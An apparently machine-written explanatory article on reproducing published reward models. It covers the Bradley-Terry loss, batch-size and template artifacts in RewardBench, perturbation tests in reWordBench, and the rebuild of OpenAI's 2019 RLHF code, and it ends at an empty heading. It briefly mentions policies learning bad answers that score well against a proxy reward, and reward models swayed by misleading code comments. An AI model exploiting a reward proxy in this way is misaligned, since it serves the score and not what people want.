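# Reproducing published reward models, and the role of auxiliary training data

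## What is a reward model, and what counts as reproducing one?

A reward model scores or ranks the outputs of a language model. Developers usually build one by taking an existing language model, called the base model, and training it on pairwise preferences, which are records of which of two answers to the same prompt a person judged better. Developers then use the reward model in place of human judges, because no team could pay people to read every answer that a training run produces. The technique became widely known with ChatGPT, and researchers have since published many reward models and methods for training them. When other groups rebuild these models, the rebuilt model sometimes scores lower than the original paper reports. How to interpret the lower score depends on what the second group repeated from the original work.

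Reward models are mainly used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and train the reward model on them. Finally, the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a set of prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point. Without it, training tends to produce bad answers that score well, because the score is only a proxy for what people want.

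The other use, best-of-N selection, needs no further training. A language model writes N answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the answer with the highest score.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models learn from pairs through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the scores of two answers, r_A and r_B, into the probability that a judge prefers A:

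P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training then minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotator's actual choice, averaged over all pairs:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the model scores the chosen answer 2.0 and the rejected one 1.0, the difference is 1.0, the probability σ(1.0) is 0.731, and the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the annotator had picked the other answer, the same scores would have given a loss of 1.313. Adding 100 to both scores leaves the difference at 1.0, so the probability and the loss don't change.

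So pairs only give information about differences between answers to the same prompt, not about an absolute level. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistics, shows that comparisons determine a unique set of scores if the analyst fixes the level with an extra constraint and the comparisons link all the items into one connected graph. Preference data for language models fail the second condition almost by design, because annotators don't compare answers to different prompts. The level is therefore free for each prompt separately. *A-IPO* (2025) states this formally: the rewards are fixed only up to a baseline that depends on the prompt and, in that paper's setting, on the user's intent. A real network shares its weights across prompts and will end up with some level for each, but the loss doesn't make a score of 2.0 on one prompt better than a 1.0 on another.

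Methods such as Direct Preference Optimization use this freedom. It trains the policy on the pairs without a separate reward model, and its implied reward contains a term that depends only on the prompt and is hard to compute. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) shows that this term cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need to be computed.

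### Three types of reward model

A scalar reward model is the most common type. Developers replace the output layer of the base model with a small linear layer that gives a single number, usually taken at the last token of the answer. The code is short, but some training choices remain unsettled. Lambert reports that most teams make only one pass over the preference data to avoid overfitting, while Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that further passes can help. If a paper doesn't state the number of passes, a reproduction that uses one may therefore differ from the original.

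A generative reward model writes its judgement as text, often with reasoning first, and the user extracts a score or a choice from that text. The simplest version is an ordinary language model prompted with grading instructions, the question and two answers. Other versions are trained specifically to judge, and the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) also lists a mixed type with one output for a number and another for a critique. Reproducing a generative reward model also requires matching the wording of the instructions, the order of the two answers, and the sampling temperature, which practitioners often set to 0 to reduce the variance of the ratings.

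A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole. Its training data label each step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the loss compares the model's prediction with the label at each step. An outcome reward model is trained in a similar way, but from a single label for the final answer. Neither needs preference pairs, and their labels give the scores an absolute level, which Bradley-Terry training does not. Where the output is a probability, 0.9 is meant to mean the same thing on every prompt. To rank whole solutions with a process reward model, the user has to combine the step scores. Lambert lists the mean, the minimum and a weighted sum that favours later steps, and these methods can rank the same solutions differently.

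### How researchers measure quality

Preference agreement is the share of test pairs on which the reward model scores the preferred answer higher. RewardBench, which Lambert and Pyatkin's group released in 2024, uses this measure, so random guessing gets 50%. Most prompts in RewardBench 2 have one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gets 25% on those. A score of 70% on one benchmark is therefore not equivalent to 70% on the other. The highest achievable score also varies between test sets. Lambert and colleagues put it at between 60 and 70% on some older preference test sets because annotators disagree, so a reward model at 68% on such a set may have little left to gain.

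The second measure is the quality of the answers that best-of-N selection picks. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) uses a typical protocol. Language models generated 16 answers to each prompt, each of 20 reward models selected the answer it scored highest, and the researchers evaluated the selected answers. They then checked whether ranking the reward models by the quality of these answers gave the same order as a benchmark.

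The third is the quality of a policy trained against the reward model. It is the closest to actual use and the hardest to interpret, since the result also depends on the learning algorithm, the penalty and the model the policy started from. Malik and colleagues found that the policy can be significantly worse when it and the reward model come from different base model lineages, so choosing the reward model with the highest benchmark score does not ensure a good policy.

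The measures can rank reward models very differently. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) compares the order of reward models for individual users' tastes on three benchmarks with their order in use. For the best benchmark, the rank correlation (Spearman's, where 1 is perfect agreement) was 0.26 with best-of-N results and 0.37 with PPO results. For the other two, it was between 0.03 and 0.14. I would not rely on the exact values, because a statistic that gives most weight to the top places is above 0.9 for the same benchmark on both. Still, matching the original on preference agreement does not show that a reproduction matches it on anything else.

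### Four tests under one name

Researchers use "reproduction" for at least four different tests, and the technical vocabulary does little to distinguish them. *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?* (Raff, Benaroch and colleagues, 2024) reviews 101 papers and sorts them into eight topics. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), a report on the NeurIPS 2019 reproducibility programme, uses its own four terms. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) sorts papers by what their authors released. The three schemes correspond roughly as follows.

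| Test | Raff and colleagues | NeurIPS 2019 report | Salunkhe and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score a released checkpoint again | reproducibility | reproducible | Run |
| Retrain from released code and data | reproducibility | reproducible | Retrain |
| Reimplement from the paper | replicability | robust (same data) or generalisable (new data) | Reimplement |
| Apply the released method to new data or a new base model | adaptability | replicable (new data) | none |

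One group puts "replicable" in the third row, and another puts it in the fourth. Raff and colleagues define adaptability in two ways, one where the original authors do the work and one where a different team does. It is therefore safer to describe what somebody did than to rely on these terms.

Scoring a released checkpoint again repeats none of the training, so a lower score comes from the evaluation or the release and cannot show that the training method is weak. Salunkhe and colleagues found seven papers where the released model card or configuration file gave a different setting from the paper. A lower score doesn't necessarily mean that anyone made a mistake. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports lower scores for Qwen3, a released language model, than its developers do, but attributes no error to either side because the evaluation protocols differed. A matching score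 doesn't show that the original result was correct either, because the same code on the same data can repeat the same errors, as *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (2024) points out.

Retraining from released code and data tests whether they are enough to reproduce the published figure. Often they are not. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) cites an attempt to reproduce eight language-processing papers with open code and data, of which two succeeded. A single failed run could be due to the random seed, the hardware, the library versions or an unrecorded setting. If runs with many different seeds fall short, that is decent evidence that the published figure was a lucky draw or that the release is incomplete. It is weaker evidence against the idea behind the method, which might work with settings that nobody wrote down.

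Reimplementing from the paper means writing new code, and often using different data or a different base model. The later rebuilds of OpenAI's early reward models are examples. Of the kinds of reproduction, this one provides the strongest evidence when it succeeds, because a different programmer got the same result, and the weakest when it fails, because so much changed at once. Edward Raff attempted 255 machine learning papers this way and succeeded with 162, as he recounts in The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning*.

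Applying a method to new data or a new base model tests whether the method generalizes, which is different from reproducing the original result. A failure shows a limit of the method but does not refute the original result. It counts against the original paper only if the paper claimed the method would generalize that far.

*RECLAIM* gives some idea of how much harder each step is, at least for AI agents. Salunkhe and colleagues gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, each with one result to recover. The best agent at each level recovered 41% of results when code, data and weights were all available, 27% when the weights were missing, and 15% when the code was missing. The agents were mid-priced (the group left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of cost), so these success rates probably understate what current systems can do. The drop between levels is more interesting than the rates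 themselves, though for the strongest agent only the difference between the first and third levels was statistically clear. In 76 of the 400 runs, the agent ran the experiment faithfully but got a result outside the tolerance. Without a human reproduction on the same machines, the group cannot tell whether these failures came from agent error, variation in seed and hardware, or errors in the papers.

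### Two explanations, and a third

When a reproduction falls short, people usually give one of two explanations. The implementation explanation is that the code, settings or evaluation differed from the original's. The method explanation is that the method adds less than the paper reported, or works only under narrower conditions.

Both have precedents in older work that Raff and colleagues review. On the implementation side, several studies changed only the software or hardware under supposedly equivalent algorithms and found large, statistically significant changes in accuracy. On the method side, researchers in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar items close together, changed network layers and optimisers along with the loss they proposed, and their comparisons made the loss look far better than it was. In multi-label prediction, later methods beat an earlier one whose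 settings nobody had retuned for the new task, but none of them improved on it once it was retuned.

The trouble is that both explanations predict the same observation, a lower number. A single shortfall cannot decide between them.

A third possibility is that the original had data or a base model that the reproduction lacked. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) has a clear example from a neighbouring field, the diagnosis of failed agent runs. The weights of one published system were unavailable, so the study substituted Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and reconstructed the prompts and decoding settings. On one test split the rebuilt system reached 25.4% accuracy against 15.9% for a simple baseline, but the p-value of 0.032 missed the study's threshold of 0.025. Even so, the new code might be correct and the method might work with the original weights. The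 study also ran another published method using that method's released code and failed to reach the reported accuracy in one protocol. It drew no conclusion about the method from those results, which I think is the right default.

The third possibility can become the method explanation. If a paper claims a general gain but the gain appears only with one particular dataset, the method works under narrower conditions than reported. If the paper plainly stated that the dataset was required, people who didn't use it ran a different experiment.

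### Auxiliary data

For reward models the missing ingredient is often auxiliary data, meaning training information beyond preference pairs. There are four main kinds:

- A unit test is a small program that runs a piece of code on a given input and checks the result. For a function that should return the largest number in a list, the test passes in 3, 9 and 2 and checks for 9.
- A reference answer is a known correct result, such as 102 for "What is 17 times 6?", against which a program or a model compares the answer given.
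- A step label marks one line of a solution as correct, neutral or incorrect.
- A written critique says in words what is wrong with an answer, for instance that a loop stops one element early.

You can't tell from the loss function whether a method needs any of this. A researcher can run unit tests on two programs, label the one that passes "chosen" and the one that fails "rejected", and train on the result with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. Lambert classifies a model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect answers as a plain Bradley-Terry model, which accurately describes the training. But a group that rebuilds the model from the loss and the architecture, and takes its pairs from a general preference dataset, has left out the source of the original labels.

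Preference strength is a borderline case, though strictly it is information beyond the pair. Annotators often record how much better the chosen answer is. For Llama 2, its 2023 language model, Meta subtracted a margin based on that strength from the score difference inside the loss. With a margin of 3, the scores of 2.0 and 1.0 from the earlier example would give a loss of 2.127 instead of 0.313, so the model has to push the two scores much further apart. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing improvements from it, but anyone who rebuilds the Llama 2 recipe from a dataset that keeps only "chosen" and "rejected" cannot compute the term.

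## Why can the same released reward model give different scores?

The same released reward model can get different scores on the same test pairs when only the batch size, the number of texts it processes at once, changes. A user of RewardBench's command-line tool found this with beaver-7b-v1.0-cost, which the PKU-Alignment group trained to score how harmful an answer is. On 985 pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, preference agreement was 0.429 (about 423 pairs) at a batch size of 1, 0.476 (about 469) at 2 and 0.480 (about 473) at 3.

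Nathan Lambert's Interconnects post *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench* describes the search for why scores changed with batch size. Batch size should affect only speed and memory, so the change looked like a serious bug in RewardBench. Most of the problems were in the released models and in Transformers, the Hugging Face library that runs most open reward models. Some make the score depend on batch size, while others have the same effect at every batch size and so are harder to notice.

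### What goes wrong inside a batch

A GPU processes a batch as a rectangular table of tokens (words or pieces of words). Texts differ in length, so the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones until they match the longest. No padding is needed at batch size 1, but at batch size 3, two of the three texts usually get some, and the amount depends on which texts share the batch. Padding should not affect the score.

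For a scalar reward model, Transformers reads the score at the end token, which marks where the text stops. Many models also use this token for padding. If the padding is on the right, identical tokens follow the real end token, and the code can read the score in the wrong place. Interconnects switched RewardBench to left padding to avoid this problem, since every text then ends at the last position in its row.

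Truncation can remove the end token altogether. When a text is longer than the permitted maximum, the tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, cuts off the right-hand end. Interconnects saw this with RewardModel-Mistral-7B-for-DPA-v1, a model from the RLHFlow group. Two of the five sequences in the printed output stop in the middle of the text, even though the settings told the tokenizer to add an end token. The model still returns a number, but from a position where nobody trained it to give a score. Interconnects turned truncation off. (Training code has to handle the end token correctly too, which mattered in the rebuilds of OpenAI's early models.)

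The clearest failure involves DeBERTa, an older language model that some early reward models use as their base. Lambert put five copies of the same text into one batch. A reward model based on GPT-NeoX gave all five the same score, −1.1133, as it should. The DeBERTa model gave them −1.98, −2.71, −2.59, −2.74 and −2.57. Transformers doesn't handle batches correctly for DeBERTa and gives no warning. Beaver is not a DeBERTa model, so this can't explain the original complaint, but other users could easily run into it. The first example listed in RewardBench's README (the instructions that come with its code) was still a DeBERTa reward model on the same UltraFeedback test split, with no batch size set, when Ecosyste.ms last copied the file in September 2025.

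The last cause is number format. Reward models often use 16-bit numbers, which are about 0.002 apart near a score of 3. The network rounds the result of each addition, so the order of the additions slightly affects the score, and a GPU may use a different order for a different batch shape. Models that encode word order with rotary position embeddings, as Llama and many others do, are particularly prone to this. Interconnects tested 32-bit numbers and found that they help but don't solve the problem.

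### Errors that stay the same at every batch size

A chat model needs its input in a chat template, which uses fixed markers to show where the user's message ends and the answer begins. The user had passed beaver plain text without its template. When Lambert used the right template, the mean score of the preferred answers rose from about 2.7 to 3.6, but the number of correct pairs at batch size 1 fell from 459 to 445. It is unclear from the post whether the padding and truncation settings also differed between these two runs. Either way, the more correct setup got fewer pairs right, so a higher accuracy doesn't prove that the evaluation is set up properly. The drop isn't very surprising, because the scores of a model trained to score harm won't necessarily match preferences about general quality, and both results are below the 50% that guessing would give.

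The number of outputs can cause another constant error. The standard Transformers class for reward models returns one number per category, and a reward model should have only one category. Interconnects found that many released reward models have more, including OpenAssistant's oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b-epoch-2.5. If two evaluation tools take different outputs as the reward, they will give different scores for the same weights on every run. Extra outputs are sometimes deliberate, though. RLHFlow's model has several because its developers trained it on more fine-grained feedback.

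Even the number of test pairs can differ between runs. Interconnects warns against using one function from Hugging Face's Accelerate library on evaluation data because it can add or remove items. Anyone comparing two runs should first check that both used the same number of pairs.

### How many pairs changed?

Interconnects published agreement rates to enough decimal places to recover the exact counts. The mean margin in this table is the average score of the preferred answers minus that of the rejected ones. "Fixes" means left padding and no truncation.

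| Run | Mean margin | Correct pairs out of 985 (batch size) | Largest difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beaver, wrong template, before fixes | −0.09 | 425 (1), 470 (5) | 45 pairs, 4.6 points |
| Beaver, right template, after fixes | −0.16 | 445 (1), 453 (3), 449 (5), 454 (20) | 9 pairs, 0.9 points |
| OpenAssistant, after fixes | 0.82 | 581 (1), 590 (5), 591 (20) | 10 pairs, 1.0 points |
| A stronger model, after fixes | 2.64 | 753 (1), 759 (5), 764 (20) | 11 pairs, 1.1 points |

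Small margins make these changes likely because preference agreement records only which of two scores is higher. An error of 0.02 in one score can reverse the result if a model gives two answers 2.01 and 2.00, but the error would have to be more than a hundred times as large if the scores were 4.2 and 1.6. The averages hardly change. Between batch sizes 1 and 20, the stronger model's mean margin changed by 0.013, but the number of correct pairs rose by 11.

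Lambert hypothesizes that better reward models have larger margins and are therefore less sensitive to this noise, so RewardBench now logs the margin. The counts after the fixes don't show this pattern, because the three models have very different mean margins but changed by similar amounts (9, 10 and 11 pairs).

The hypothesis could still be right, because these are net changes. If 30 pairs become correct and 21 become wrong, the count rises by only 9. The number of pairs with a margin close to zero also matters more than the mean margin, which measures it only indirectly. If the margins follow a bell curve, the published averages and agreement rates imply that about 17 pairs have margins within 0.1 of zero for the stronger model, 22 for OpenAssistant's and between 50 and 60 for beaver. Comparing the runs pair by pair would settle the question, and RewardBench can save the individual scores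 needed to do this.

Rounding alone is unlikely to explain the 45-pair difference before the fixes, because it should turn roughly as many pairs wrong as right. Beaver's mean margin was −0.0865 at batch size 1 and −0.0867 at batch size 5, so the pairs that changed must have had nearly equal scores, perhaps exactly equal ones. Exact ties would account for both the size and the direction of the change. If a prompt fills the whole permitted length, truncation removes both answers and leaves two identical texts. At batch size 1 these get identical scores, and Lambert and colleagues' scoring rule counts a tie as a loss. In a larger batch, rounding might give the two copies slightly different scores, and about half of these pairs would then become correct by chance, so about 90 such pairs would produce the difference. Interconnects doesn't test this explanation, which may be wrong, since the GPT-NeoX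 model gave identical texts identical scores within a batch. Counting the pairs with equal scores at each batch size would take a minute and would help check it.

The post concludes that an error of 1 to 3% is unavoidable on most results. On 985 pairs, that is about 10 to 30 pairs. The differences after the fixes are at the bottom of this range, or between 1.5 and 2% as a share of the correct pairs, so the estimate looks reasonable and perhaps slightly generous. It doesn't cover the difference in the original complaint, which was 50 pairs, or 5.1 points. Most of that was avoidable, since the right template and two preprocessing changes reduced beaver's difference to 9 pairs.

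On a test set of this size, batch size alone can explain a one-point gap between a reproduced score and the published one, but a five-point gap needs a further explanation. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes for a typical model with 8 billion parameters, so running it at three batch sizes is a quick way to find out how much the score moves. This variation adds to sampling error, which is how much the score would change with different test pairs.

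### The same judgements can give different totals

Two groups can get the same result on every pair and still publish different scores if they combine the benchmark's subsets differently. In the README's subset results, beaver got 132 of 447 maths pairs right (29.5%) and 628 of 984 code pairs right (63.8%). Pooling all the pairs gives a reasoning score of 53.1%, while RewardBench weights maths and code equally, which gives 46.7%. This 6.4-point difference is larger than any change caused by batch size.

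The choice of subsets also affects rankings. The overall score in the original RewardBench paper includes older preference test sets at half weight. On this basis, RM-Mistral-7B scored 79.3 and stablelm-2-12b-chat scored 77.4. Without the older sets, they would score 79.8 and 81.0, reversing their order. Two models in the same table have no result for the older sets, and their printed scores match a plain average of the other four sections. Anyone reproducing a score should therefore compare subset scores before totals.

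### What happens when the test inputs change slightly?

So far the test texts have stayed the same. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, changed them in ways that should leave the right ranking intact, and measured how often reward models still preferred the right answer. They took the pairs in RewardBench and applied 28 transformations, of three types:

- Controlled changes follow a template, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and of both answers.
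- Naturalistic changes imitate the noise of real use, such as typos, paraphrases, or a translation into Spanish and back.
- Targeted changes apply to one domain, such as renaming the variables in a program.

Both answers usually get the same transformation. Adding quotation marks may make both answers worse, but the better one should still score higher. Some transformations are deliberately misleading. One adds the comment "# bad" to each line of the correct program and "# good" to each line of the faulty one, without changing what either program does.

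The group tested seven scalar reward models and three generative ones from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024, as well as GPT-4o. These results show the percentage of pairs that one model of each kind ranked correctly before and after the change.

| Change | Skywork-Reward 8B (scalar) | Skywork-Critic 70B (generative) | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quotation marks around everything | 91 → 92 | 95 → 95 | 88 → 87 |
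| Paraphrase | 91 → 75 | 92 → 82 | 85 → 79 |
| Letters replaced by lookalikes from other alphabets | 90 → 59 | 92 → 59 | 85 → 76 |
| Answer formats swapped (maths) | 95 → 73 | 97 → 83 | 79 → 59 |
| "# bad" in both programs | 93 → 93 | 99 → 99 | 99 → 96 |
| "# bad" in the correct program, "# good" in the faulty one | 93 → 22 | 99 → 42 | 99 → 69 |

The misleading comments pushed eight of the eleven models below 50%, but few evaluations would contain anything so extreme. Paraphrasing is closer to what happens in practice, and it lowered every model's score by roughly 7 to 16 points. Part of that drop may come from the paraphrases themselves, which Llama-3-70B wrote and Wu and colleagues checked by hand only on a small scale.

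The maths result is the most relevant for reproductions. In RewardBench's maths pairs, the correct solution always has its final answer in a LaTeX box, and the wrong solution always gives it under a heading "# Answer". When the group swapped the two formats, the scalar Skywork model lost 22 points. The raw scores fell for correct solutions and rose for wrong ones, so the models had been relying on the format to some extent. The score of internlm2-20b-reward barely changed (94 before, 95 after). Somebody who rebuilds the maths test from the same problems but formats all the answers alike could see a drop of this size even if their code is correct.

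Rankings also changed, and the best scalar model on the original pairs was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 transformations. QRM-Llama3.1-8B did better after several of them. Adding meaningless phrases such as "and true is true" to the texts raised its score from 71% to 83%.

These drops come from the model's own sensitivity to wording, so no evaluation setting will remove them. The batch-size problem is different because it comes from how people run the model. Whether contact with the test data caused the high scores on the original wording is a separate question about the benchmark.

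Wu and colleagues also trained a model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. It scored 66.4% on the Chat Hard section of RewardBench, against 70.6% for the same model trained normally, but 57.7% against 54.1% on the transformed pairs. A reproduction that scores slightly lower on the published benchmark may therefore still hold up better when the wording changes.

### Settings of generative reward models

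The evaluator has more to decide with a generative reward model, which has no score to read at a particular token. Wu and colleagues used two methods in the same study. For the three released generative models, they compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token, which required no sampling and made every judgement readable. They asked GPT-4o to reply with 1 or 2. The released models also came with their own judging prompts, and a different prompt tests them on something their developers didn't train them for.

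For RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt: one shows the model all four answers and asks for the best, and the other shows one answer at a time and asks for a rating from 1 to 10. Because there is no agreed best way to prompt a judge, they published the better result for each model, which is fair to the models but makes the scores harder to reproduce. The code uses the first kind of prompt by default, so a user who doesn't know that a published score came from ratings may get a lower score even when running the test correctly.

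Ratings also produce many ties. Malik and colleagues, who found that language models tend to give several of the four answers the same rating, award half a point if the correct answer shares the top rating with one other, a third if it shares with two, and a quarter if all four are equal. Suppose the correct answer gets the highest rating on 60% of prompts and ties for highest with one wrong answer on another 20%. The score is 70% with partial credit, 60% if ties count as losses, and 75% if the evaluator leaves them out. KwaiVGI asks for accuracy both with and without ties on *VideoGen-RewardBench*, its benchmark for reward models that judge generated video, which avoids the problem.

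The order of the answers matters if the model tends to favour one position. A judge that recognises the better answer in 60% of pairs and picks whichever comes first in the rest would score 100% if the better answer always came first, 60% if it always came second, and about 80% if the order were random. It would also score 60% if every pair were run in both orders and counted as correct only when the judge picked the better answer both times. A real judge is unlikely to be this biased, but anyone reproducing a score still needs to know whether the original evaluation fixed the order, randomised it, or ran every pair both ways, and if both, how it counted inconsistent judgements.

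Temperature controls how random the model's text is. Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI applications, sets it to 0 in its sample code for comparing two answers, and the code can also swap the order of the answers. A temperature of 0 removes deliberate randomness but not the rounding differences described earlier. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model writes, and the rest of its reasoning may then differ.

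Taking several votes on each pair makes a model's judgments more consistent, but whether its total score rises depends on how many pairs it usually gets right. If a model judges a pair correctly 70% of the time, a majority of three independent votes is right 78% of the time, and a majority of five is right 84% of the time. If the model is right only 30% of the time, a majority of three is right 22% of the time. RewardBench can also combine votes from different models, and it requires an odd number of models to prevent ties in a two-way vote.

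Scores also depend on how the evaluator counts replies that the code can't read, for instance because the model refuses to judge or gets the format wrong. Arize's sample code marks such replies invalid and scores them 0. If a model gets 80 pairs right, 15 wrong and gives 5 unreadable replies, it scores 80% under this rule, 82.5% if unreadable replies get half a point, and 84.2% if the evaluator drops them. The rule matters most on safety questions, where the providers' own filters may have blocked some requests, as Malik and colleagues note.

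RewardBench's current code fixes some of these choices. It shows all four answers together unless the user asks for ratings. It always uses ratings for the Ties subset, where questions have several correct answers (such as naming a colour of the rainbow) and a prompt can have more than 20 answers to score. For scalar models, it takes the chat template from the tokenizer, and only older models, such as Beaver, need one on the command line. The README now has a command for Beaver with the right template and a batch size of 16. The other examples use batch sizes of 8, 32 and 128, so a published score should still be reported with its batch size.

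## What did it take to reproduce OpenAI's early reward models?

Reproducing OpenAI's early reward models required renting a particular type of GPU, finding substitutes for lost data, and reading old code closely for details that the papers omit or describe differently. Shengyi Huang is the first author of two reproductions, published in 2023 and 2024. The first matched the training curves of OpenAI's original program on simple tasks. The second reproduced the finding that larger reward models are more accurate. Neither tested whether OpenAI's published figures could be reproduced with OpenAI's own models.

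### Getting the 2019 code to run

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained OpenAI's language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. Their labels weren't quite pairwise preferences. A person saw four candidate texts and picked the best, and the loss compares the winner's score with all four:

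loss = −log( e^(r_best) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)) )

With two candidates, this is the Bradley-Terry loss. The style tasks needed about 5,000 such choices, and the summarisation tasks up to 60,000.

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), by Huang, Tianlin Liu and Leandro von Werra, describes how they rewrote OpenAI's program in PyTorch, a newer software framework, and got the original running to compare the two. The original used TensorFlow 1, which doesn't work on the newer A100 GPUs. A single older V100 has too little memory because the program can't process a batch in smaller pieces, and eight V100s with 16 GB each also run out. The program worked only on eight V100s with 32 GB each, a machine that only Amazon rented out, at $31.21 an hour. A summarisation run took almost four days and cost nearly $3,000.

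Some of the data had also disappeared. In *About bookCorpus and tldr/train-subset.json*, a thread on Hugging Face's site, shuyuthriving asked for missing files, including the book passages and a subset of the Reddit training posts. According to the thread, they are no longer available. Huang, Liu and von Werra substituted similar public datasets and warn that this may have changed performance. Some of the human labels survived because OpenAI had released them with the code. But those labels are for text generated by the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used for their main experiments, while the released code only handles the 124-million version. Anyone who uses the release unmodified therefore trains a small reward model on text from a larger model.

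When the new program and the original used the same data and settings, their learning curves on the two style tasks were nearly identical. This is good evidence that the two programs do the same thing. It provides little evidence about the paper's main result, that people preferred the trained model's continuations to the untrained model's 86 to 88% of the time, because that result depends on human raters and the larger model.

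The paper alone would have been a poor guide. Its printed loss has no minus sign, so a program that minimised it as written would learn to give the best answer the lowest score. Labelers preferred one summarisation model to another 71% of the time according to the introduction, but 64% according to the results table. In the main text, researchers and hired labelers agreed on Reddit summaries 46% of the time, but in the appendix that figure is 38%, and 46% is how often the labelers agreed with each other.

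A wrong sign can be hard to notice. During the 2019 project, a code change flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Flipping only the reward would usually have produced gibberish. With both flipped, the model wrote fluent text that was as bad as possible by the labelers' standards. The researchers were asleep and found out only after training had finished.

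### Putting the scores on a fixed scale

OpenAI's 2019 code adjusts the reward model's scores so that they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It samples answers from the original language model, scores them, and measures the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores. It then replaces every score r with

g × r + b, where g = 1/σ and b = −g × μ

If the measured mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 2, then g is 0.5 and b is −1.5. An answer that scored 5 now scores 1, and an average answer scores 0. The code calculates g and b once before training the reward model and once after.

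The paper mentions the normalisation in one sentence, and a reproduction could easily leave out the second adjustment without affecting preference agreement, because multiplying all scores by a positive number and adding a constant never changes which of two answers scores higher. The omission can still affect the policy. If the scores are spread twice as widely, the penalty for moving the policy away from its starting point counts for half as much.

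The code also gives a flat score of −1, well below average on the normalised scale, to any continuation without a full stop in the right place. If the average score were −3, the same −1 would reward the policy for leaving out the full stop. Two reward models with identical preference agreement could therefore train very different policies.

### Two versions of Adam

The most surprising detail in the 2023 reproduction is that PyTorch and TensorFlow implement Adam, the algorithm that updates the network's weights during training, slightly differently, even though both use the same setting names.

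For each weight, Adam starts from the gradient, g, which gives the direction and size of the change that would affect the loss most.

1. Adam keeps a running average of the gradient, m, and one of the squared gradient, v. At every step, m becomes β1 × m + (1 − β1) × g, and v becomes β2 × v + (1 − β2) × g². Usual values are 0.9 for β1 and 0.999 for β2.
2. Both averages start at zero, so they are too small at first. Adam corrects for this at step t by dividing m by 1 − β1^t and v by 1 − β2^t.
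3. PyTorch divides the corrected m by the square root of the corrected v, after adding a small constant, epsilon (ε), to that square root. Epsilon prevents division by a number close to zero. The result, times the learning rate α, is the change in the weight.
4. TensorFlow adds epsilon to the square root of the uncorrected v and puts the corrections into the learning rate.

Writing both in the same form shows where they differ. With c = √(1 − β2^t) / (1 − β1^t), the changes are

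PyTorch: α × c × m / (√v + ε × √(1 − β2^t))

TensorFlow: α × c × m / (√v + ε)

With ε at 0.00001 and β2 at 0.999, PyTorch's extra term at step 1 is 0.00001 × √0.001, or about 0.00000032. TensorFlow's is 0.00001, about 32 times as large. PyTorch's term reaches 0.0000031 by step 100 and 0.000008 by step 1,000, so the difference gradually disappears. No single value of ε in PyTorch can reproduce TensorFlow's updates, because the ratio between the two terms changes at every step.

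How much this matters depends on the size of the gradient. At the first step, the two formulas give these changes, as a share of the learning rate:

| Gradient | PyTorch | TensorFlow | PyTorch's change is larger by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.999 | 0.969 | 1.03 |
| 0.0001 | 0.909 | 0.240 | 3.8 |
| 0.000001 | 0.091 | 0.003 | 29 |

To measure the effect, Hugging Face recorded the prompts, answers and rewards from a run of the original program and trained on them with each version of Adam. After two passes, the approximate KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy had moved, was 0.00237 with PyTorch's Adam and 0.00037 with TensorFlow's, a factor of about 6. PPO limits how much the probability of a token can change in one update, and this limit took effect 4.4 times as often with PyTorch's Adam. The largest increase in any token's probability was 81% with PyTorch and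 23% with TensorFlow. Hugging Face also wrote a version of Adam in PyTorch that uses TensorFlow's formula. With that version, the largest increase was 25%, and the KL divergence was within 1% of TensorFlow's.

In full training runs, the choice made little difference to the smallest GPT-2 but produced noticeably more aggressive updates in the largest, GPT-2 XL. This may be because individual gradients are smaller in the larger model, but this is a guess.

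All these measurements are of the policy, but the reward model may be just as exposed to the difference. With 5,000 labels in batches of 8, its training on a style task lasts only 625 steps, and at the last step PyTorch's term is still about a third below TensorFlow's. The learning rate also falls to zero over the run, so the early steps, where the two versions differ most, have the most effect. This doesn't establish that the reward model is any less accurate, and larger early steps might even help when training is so short.

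Other functions also differ between the two frameworks, though not always with much effect. For the same nine numbers, TensorFlow's variance function divided by nine and gave 0.0667, while PyTorch's default divided by eight and gave 0.0750. With 10,000 numbers, the difference would be 0.01%.

### The summaries that could not be reproduced

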